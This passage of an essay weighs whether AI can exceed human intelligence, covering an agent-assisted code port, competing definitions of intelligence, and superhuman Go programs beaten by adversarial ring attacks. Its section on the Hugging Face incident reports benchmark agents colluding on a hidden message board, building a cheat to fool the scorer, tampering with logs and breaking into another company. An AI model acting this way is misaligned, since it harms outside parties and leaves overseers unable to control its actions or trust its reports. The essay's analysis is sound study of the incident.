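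According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* (2026), he first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) lists the next steps, including an analysis of how long the program needs each piece of memory, a trial on three files, and automated workflows for the rest. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also mentions adversarial review, which looks for faults in the new code.

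devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported in May that the port had taken six days and that 99.8% of Bun's test suite passed. At an earlier stage the new code had produced more than 16,000 compiler errors and could not run any JavaScript, and Sumner later wrote that he hadn't expected it to work so quickly. He also said there was a very high chance that he would throw all of it away.

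Sumner kept the Rust version of Bun, and he says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used it since 17 June. According to him, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison found a Bun version number newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that it uses the Rust version.

Sumner chose the aim, the language, the translation rules and the standard of success, and he decided whether to use the result. Claude helped him turn his preferences into rules, then decided in detail how to express the old program in Rust. It produced 960,000 lines in six days, an average of about 110 lines a minute, day and night. One engineer could not have read the code that fast, so the checking must have relied heavily on automated tests and reviews.

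This shows that a person can hand over an enormous number of small decisions to an AI system. It is weaker evidence about jobs in general, because a port is unusually well specified. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and Bun's developers had spent years building tests that could detect differences between the two. Few people who ask for a marketing plan can supply a comparable specification or set of tests.

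### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions other than what the text notes.

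According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat meant to work on every task in the benchmark. They then spent days coordinating efforts to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages in total and about 700 agents in the attack. One agent judged another's actions malicious and refused to take part.

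Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Either aim could help the agents score higher. The evidence for both is imperfect, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed and six days is a short time to reconstruct what 1,200 agents did.

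One interpretation of the incident is that the agents directed their own work. OpenAI's staff did not plan the message board, the division of labour or the attack on another company, and the agents continued for days. Another interpretation is that the agents carried out badly specified instructions. OpenAI had given them a test with a score, and they raised the score in ways nobody had thought to rule out. An employee whose bonus depends only on sales might lie to customers for the same reason, and her manager would deserve some of the blame.

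The two accounts are compatible. Bad specification explains where the agents' aim came from, but not how they chose to pursue it. To get from "score well" to an attack on Hugging Face, they had to choose subgoals that no person had given them, which is self-direction as premise 2 uses the term. The incident is much weaker evidence that agents set their own ultimate aims, because they were still working on somebody else's test and there is little sign that they had adopted an aim unconnected with it.

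According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. These cases show that agents sometimes choose methods their operators would have forbidden, but a list of incidents can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Which functions people still perform

Agents now choose the steps in software work, and on well-specified jobs they choose nearly all of them. Premise 2 is true of that kind of work. Agents also do much of the checking and correcting when something dependable, such as a test suite, exposes their errors. Without such a check, a person has to judge the result, and the company records Naam cites suggest that the person will often find it inadequate.

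People still start most jobs, but no person started the attack on Hugging Face, which began as a step in a job already under way. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time if it had known what they were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

People still set the aims, and agents seem to be weakest at the judgement this takes. In the tests behind METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which meant deciding what was worth measuring. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), drawing on a separate METR investigation, reported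 that human researchers remained in control of research this autumn even at Anthropic, where AI does a growing share of it.

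## What it means for one actor to be more intelligent than another

An agent could choose all of its own steps and still choose badly, so evidence of self-direction does not settle premise 3, that AI can exceed human cognitive ability across domains. To judge that premise, we need a way to compare actors that are good at different things. Most proposals score each actor on many tasks and add up the scores, weighted by how much each task counts.

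Suppose a human and a machine attempt three tasks, with scores from 0 to 1.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Total with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Total with weights 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

When task A counts most, the human's total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9, or about 0.64, and the machine is ahead. The human is well ahead when task C counts most, even though neither one's abilities have changed. When ability profiles are uneven, "more intelligent" has no definite meaning until somebody picks the weights.

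The exception is an actor that is better at every task. If the machine raised its scores on tasks B and C to 0.95, it would lead under any positive weights. The main definitions of intelligence differ largely in where their weights come from, or in how they are meant to work without weights.

### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, and that values of *g* from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

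A simple way to calculate *g* is to put all the tests on a common scale and add up each person's results:

*g* = Σ *w*ⱼ × *z*ⱼ

Here *z*ⱼ is how far above or below average the person scored on test *j*, and the weights *w*ⱼ are the ones that make the total capture as much of the variation between people as possible. A test that correlates with most of the others gets a large weight, without anyone having to decide which abilities matter.

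Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson had offered another explanation by 1916. If every test draws on many small abilities, and the tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even without a general capacity.

Krakauer applied the method to 39 language models, using 14 benchmarks as the tests. Among the 19 models with complete results on five core benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. That is a larger share than *g* explains in people, but the models are not a sample of a natural population. Developers build each one to beat its predecessors, train them on much the same text and aim at known benchmarks. Later models therefore tend to beat earlier ones at everything, which by itself produces correlations. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 77%. On four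 of the benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

A bigger difficulty for premise 3 is that *g* describes how members of one population differ from each other. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other mental tests too, but a pocket calculator is not. An IQ of 130 helps predict a person's other abilities because mental abilities are correlated among people, and those correlations may not hold for a machine with the same score.

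### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that did not depend on people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The range matters because a specialist can fail when its task changes. They pointed out that if someone altered the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

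Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in *E*.

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything observed so far into a next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It also defines the goal, since the agent tries to collect reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
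- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the weighted total.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, it does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps track of the results will work this out and change its guess.

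*V* is an expected value, so a lucky outcome does not make an actor more intelligent. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and the player keeps a note by answering yes. The player does not know that answering yes in round 13 will get him shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer no in that round and survive, but yes would still have been the more intelligent answer.

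An environment's weight is 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits would give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the weights that put the machine ahead in the example above. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

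*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, because problems that short programs can describe are not necessarily the important ones. An environment that contains a depressed patient, for example, would take an enormously long program to describe, so skill at helping her would hardly affect the total.

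The measure is also hard to use. No program can calculate *K* for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the measure difficult to turn into a practical test. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language alters each length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But changes of at most two bits are enough to turn weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 into 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, which reverses the ranking in the table. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Hutter and Legg, accept in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, that the choice of language may matter in practice.

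### Chollet's efficiency at learning

Legg and Hutter asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do more. The software engineer François Chollet emphasises learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. As Krakauer summarises the argument, benchmarks measure skill, and developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data.

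Suppose a woman and a program reach the same strength at a new board game, she after 50 games and the program after five million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but she would be much more intelligent by Chollet's definition because she needed far less practice. By this definition, she could still be the more intelligent of the two even if the program played another five million games and then beat her every time, so losing to a machine doesn't prove that the machine is more intelligent.

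A fair comparison has to account for what each player had before learning the game. The human player had played other games, and she had a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. For this reason, Chollet built his ARC puzzles on basic ideas that people pick up very early, such as objects and counting. The result also depends on whether learning speed is measured per game or per day. If the program plays its five million games in a day and she needs a week for her 50, she learns faster per game but the program learns faster per day.

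Both skill and learning efficiency matter to premise 3. In familiar kinds of contest, the more skilled actor wins. In a new kind of pandemic or financial crisis, nobody can practise five million times beforehand, so an actor that learns from a handful of cases has a large advantage.

### Scores relative to people

Other researchers measure intelligence against human performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, hearing and speed. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests, and a total score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but nothing for storing new long-term memories.

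Weighting the abilities equally is simple, but it is a choice, as is adding the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares several ways of combining such scores, arguing that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area and that a severe weakness in one area usually handicaps a person in others. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root lowers GPT-5's overall score from 57% to zero, because its memory score is zero.

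Hendrycks and colleagues' scale also stops at 100%. A system that far exceeded every mathematician would get the same 10 points for mathematics as one that matched a good student. The test can therefore establish parity with an educated adult, but not the superiority claimed in premise 3.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond parity with humans and rates performance on five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, Emerging means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, Competent means at least the median of skilled adults, Expert the 90th percentile, Virtuoso the 99th, and Superhuman better than everybody. Each level can be narrow or general. A chess engine, for example, is Superhuman but narrow. The survey also reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing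 and propose five levels of generality as well.

Morris also worked on DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of people that a system beats on each faculty. It does not add the ten results together, but somebody still has to decide how to weight the separate tests within a faculty such as social cognition.

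A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone in the sample. But Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. For example, the top 1% of a sample of 1,000 adults is ten people, and probably none of them is a leading physicist.

They also recommend testing the whole system, including its harness and built-in tools. By that standard, better software around a model makes the system more intelligent, which is odd, since a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They argue that people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

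### AGI and superintelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Writers have since defined it in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists definitions that require a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, or to conduct new scientific research at expert level. Software that can't process sound might do most paid desk work and still fall short of Hendrycks's definition, which gives sound 10% of the total score. Expectations also change. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

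Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models have uneven abilities. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human interest. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 experts, the ASI would do the equivalent of more than 200,000 person-years of work in a year.

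The 2010 limit keeps the standard fixed as technology improves and makes people more capable. Without it, the experts could in theory build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies running in parallel, so the comparison is between two large groups.

They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI when it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They preferred the comparison with experts because the word "obsolescence" is misleading. Even if people could not improve an ASI's thinking, they would still be needed to get results from it that humans find worthwhile. The obsolescence bar could be much higher than the expert one, since people might keep adding something useful to very capable systems for a long time.

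These definitions already include some of the comparison with groups and people who use AI, which the four premises leave to premise 4. An ASI in the preferred sense would outperform very large groups limited to 2010 tools, but a present-day laboratory with its own AI might still keep up. Under the obsolescence definition, adding people would make no difference, and most of premise 4 would be true by definition.

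### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He noted that a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do.

Kelly is right that there is no natural single scale, and the three-task example shows why this matters. Krakauer similarly suggests thinking of humans, animals and machines as occupying different regions of a space of abilities. But comparisons can still be meaningful. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon wins under any scoring table. Squirrels remember acorns better than people do, but they would outrank people only if nearly all the weight went to finding acorns, and no one would seriously propose that weighting.

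The objection also implies that humans have never been the most intelligent actors, because no actor could be more intelligent than another. Anyone who finds that absurd already accepts that actors can be ranked across many dimensions, at least when the gap between them is wide.

In an actual contest, the goal determines how much each ability matters. If a company and an AI system compete to design a drug, for example, they need to be good at chemistry but not at poetry. A machine with large gaps in its abilities could therefore outthink people in many contests they care about without being more intelligent overall.

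### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun went further than Kelly in December 2025, when he was about to leave Meta, by saying on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because the brain lacks the memory to search through so many possible moves.

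Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. Under that theorem, all methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. (Legg and Hutter avoid this result by giving simple environments more weight.) But Hassabis argued that the brain's architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

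The theoretical part of this reply is rather weak because it depends on the condition "given enough time, memory and data". A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Chess and the 747 are better evidence, because evolution didn't prepare anyone for either, although they took many people and several centuries of accumulated knowledge. LeCun showed only that people are bad at some things. Human intelligence can still usefully be called general, just as a doctor can usefully be called a general practitioner even though she can't perform heart surgery.

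The disagreement was mostly about the concept. A month later at Davos, Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also denied that language models were a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). LeCun has since proposed replacing "AGI" with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". The Decoder reports the objection that a definition limited to what humans can do is not general.

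Premise 3 does not need the word "general". It requires AI to exceed people in every area in which people think, whether or not those areas together make up a general ability. Genewein and colleagues mention a similar restriction, to tasks of current and future human interest. If LeCun is right that humans are specialised, that is also a reason to expect machines to surpass them outside their speciality.

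### Knowledge, speed, wisdom and consciousness

A library contains more knowledge than any reader but can't use it, so Legg and Hutter counted knowledge only so far as an agent can apply it. Psychologists similarly distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 language models and concluded that benchmark scores mostly reflect crystallised intelligence and would be better described as "achievement". Acquired knowledge can still give an actor the advantage. For example, a doctor who has read every case report may well diagnose a rare disease before a cleverer colleague who has not.

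Speed is harder to separate from intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues include it among their ten abilities, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A program that runs on a chip twice as fast gives the same answers sooner, but it would be strange to call it twice as intelligent. When there is a deadline, though, the faster program can consider more options and may give a better answer. A late answer can also be useless, as when a self-driving car recognises a pedestrian too late to stop.

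Wisdom includes judging which aims are worth having, but Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence rewards an agent for reaching whatever goal the environment sets, so a brilliant fraudster could score very well. Not everyone would separate wisdom from intelligence this way. Alfred Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test, considered judgement or "good sense" fundamental to intelligence. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and want researchers to test both. An AI could therefore exceed people in every faculty on their list but still be unsuited to running a hospital.

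None of these measures tests for consciousness. Burnell and colleagues rate what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so, though they regard conscious thought as critical to human problem solving. If some problems require consciousness, an unconscious machine will fail at them and score lower.

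## Why human ability may not be the upper limit

Like Russell, the philosopher David Chalmers judged intelligence by behaviour and set consciousness aside in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that people will be able to build machines as intelligent as themselves (the equivalence premise) and that more intelligent ones will follow soon afterwards (the extension premise). He also expected those machines to design far better ones, but AI could exceed people even if that never happened.

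### From equal to more intelligent

Chalmers gives two arguments that AI can match human intelligence. The first, like Turing's, is based on the brain. If the brain is a machine in the same sense as the heart, a close enough simulation of it will be as intelligent as the person. The second is based on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce it much faster.

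Neither argument shows that building human-level AI is easy. Chalmers allows that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, a worry Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. People could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligent life, even if it had failed to do so on a billion others. Still, a single success shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible. According to Maden's *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (2024), Daniel Dennett accepted that runaway machine intelligence was possible in principle, but thought it was orders of magnitude harder to achieve than its enthusiasts claimed. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI, though in 2010 he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

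The extension premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't either, because a more accurate simulation of a person's brain is no more intelligent than that person. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, and developers build today's AI with machine learning.

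Given that definition, the premise depends almost entirely on whether the method that first reaches human level can still improve. A method could improve for years and then stop improving at that level. Training a model to predict human text could plausibly stop there, but reinforcement learning is less likely to, because it can reward answers that no person has found.

Chalmers also considers the objection that humans are already at the top of the scale, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit, and he points out that designers can jump to a distant design without passing through every step in between. Human brains also evolved under limits that don't apply to data centres. A brain has to run on about 20 watts of power from food, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis.

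Both premises hold only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Defeaters could include war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He thought the last two were the most likely. His conclusion, like premise 3, is therefore about what AI can become.

### Six advantages of digital intelligence

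Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve.

The first human limit is the speed of input and output. Language models can take in several books in seconds. Marc Brysbaert estimated in 2019 that adults read about 240 words of English a minute. At that rate, a 90,000-word novel takes more than six hours. Brilliant people have this limit too, because they have the same sort of eyes and mouths as everyone else.

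Computers can also speed up thinking by running each step faster or by following many lines of reasoning at once. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and people can't replace them with faster ones. The brain makes up for this with about 86 billion neurons working in parallel, so a chip that switches billions of times a second does not make an AI think millions of times faster than a person.

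Memory is the third advantage. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold about four items in mind at once. A language model can work from hundreds of thousands of tokens. But Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that current models still have trouble with very long texts and with learning continuously from experience.

The other three advantages come from the fact that an AI system is software.

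- **Independence from particular hardware.** An AI can move to a newer or more efficient computer. A person's memories cannot leave her brain, and they are lost when it dies.
- **Lossless copying.** A surgeon trains for over a decade, and her hospital cannot make a second surgeon out of her. The next one has to start as a student. A copy of an AI has everything the original had learned, and its owner can pause it, back it up and restore it.
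- **Sharing of learned experience.** Copies of a model can pool recordings of what they did and even the adjustments to their weights. People have to squeeze what they have learned into words, which the listener then has to unpack.

Shared recordings can mislead an AI that learns from them. Suppose a doctor gives a strong drug only to patients who look grey, and the records don't mention colour. The AI may conclude that the drug kills people, when the doctor gave it to patients who were already dying. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching somebody else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them.

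Neil Lawrence argues that a narrow communication channel can be useful. Because people can say so little per second, they have to form compact, general ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can exchange everything may never need such ideas, or learn to form them. Training on human text probably gives language models many of these ideas, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

### What copying buys

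Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days. She has to do 10 days of the work in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before, but she could divide the other 90 among any number of helpers. With *N* equally good workers who each think *k* times faster than she does, the project takes

(10 + 90/*N*) / *k* days.

Ten thousand copies working at her speed finish the divisible part in 13 minutes, but the whole project still takes just over 10 days, so they are only about 10 times faster than she is. This is Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human overseers. If the copies also think 10 times faster, the project takes about one day, which is about 100 times faster than she is. But thinking faster saves almost no time if the sequential part involves no thinking, such as waiting 10 days for cells to grow.

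Copies of an AI system are also getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They caution that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

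Neither speed nor number is the same as having better ideas. Vernor Vinge made the point in 1993 by wondering whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of hitting on an idea, the chance that at least one of *N* copies does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each copy of a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an idea, 10,000 copies will almost certainly find it, though copying doesn't help if the chance is zero. This calculation is too optimistic because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, as GPT-5 did in METR's repeated runs. Somebody also has to recognise a good answer among the 10,000, which is easy for a formal proof and hard for a peace plan. Copying therefore makes rare successes reliable mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

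### Chess and Go

Board games are the clearest case of machines passing through the human range without stopping in it. Mac Hack, which entered human chess tournaments in 1967, played like a weak club player. Belle reached master strength in 1983, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. The climb took thirty years, and programs have kept improving. Under the rating system chess players use, someone rated *D* points below her opponent should score on average

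1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. The strongest engines now have ratings of around 3,600, some 700 points above any human's best. A gap of 700 gives the human fewer than two points from 100 games. The figure is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other.

Programmers wrote much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2018, started with only the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability *p*(*a*) for each move *a*, together with a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search program uses the network to explore what might follow and spends a share π(*a*) of its effort on each move. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce

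(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *z* is the actual result. The first term penalises bad forecasts, and the second pulls the network's first guess towards the moves that the search preferred. Say the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 0.05, but the search finds that it wins and spends 60% of its effort on it. After training, the network will suggest such sacrifices more readily, so the next search starts from a better guess. Human games play no part in this, so there is no reason for it to stop at human strength.

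AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a later 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. Its training took about 44 million games, so by Chollet's standard it was a very slow learner.

In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes its "Move 37", which went against centuries of accepted wisdom and has been studied ever since. The paper concludes that programs trained on rewards can create new knowledge and do more than blend their training examples. That seems right for games, where a program can test a strange move with almost no harm if it fails, but a surgeon who tests a strange operation could injure a patient.

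### How an amateur beat the strongest Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy. This attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early when playing without search, which lost the game under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained the attacker again, and it found a more serious weakness.

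In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, a move can take over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo still lost 72% of games at that setting, probably because the search kept relying on a network that misjudged rings.

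The attacking program loses even to amateur Go players. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur on the team, studied its games and then used the same trick, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness.

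None of the repairs these researchers tested has held up. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a KataGo network from May 2024 that had practised much more on such positions. A new attacker beat it 56% of the time, even at 65,536 visits.

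Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns to improve. The resulting version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and it also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, the method that took Go programs past human strength. A program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent who exploits rings, and so may never learn that it misjudges them.

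### What "superhuman" means

After these results, Adam Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". A forum post about the research was titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

The title is right if "superhuman" means that no human can win by any method, but in ordinary play the programs are clearly ahead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He chose the handicap because, he said in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, people cannot beat AI in an even game. He lost the first game and won the next two. KataGo had a 20-second time limit, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual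 AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin was not confident that he could repeat the result, and three games are few, but they suggest that KataGo was roughly two stones stronger than he was under those conditions.

Wang's comparison is somewhat unfair to machines. Nobody can stop Shin from learning while they play him for months to find his blind spots, which he may well have. But a professional who lost a ring of stones this way would be unlikely to repeat the mistake, and novices can quickly learn to defend against the trick. KataGo needed retraining, and even then it mostly learned to stop the versions it had trained against.

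This matters more to premise 3 when somebody is looking for the weakness. Being better on average is enough for a weather forecaster, because it has no opponent. But thousands of people try to get past a bank's fraud detector, and one reliable trick may be all they need. An AI could therefore be more capable than people in a field and still lose contests in it.

### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI would level off near human intelligence, but they also list limits that apply to any intelligence. Some come from logic, such as the fact that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Others come from complexity, because many problems become unmanageable as they grow. Checking every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices means going through 2^*n* cases. A machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices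 in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. These limits often apply to exact solutions in the worst case, and an approximate answer may be good enough in practice.

The brain is far from the physical limits on how fast signals can travel and how little energy computation can use. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light travels 2.5 million times faster. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could in theory power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts could in theory power about 7,000 times that many operations.

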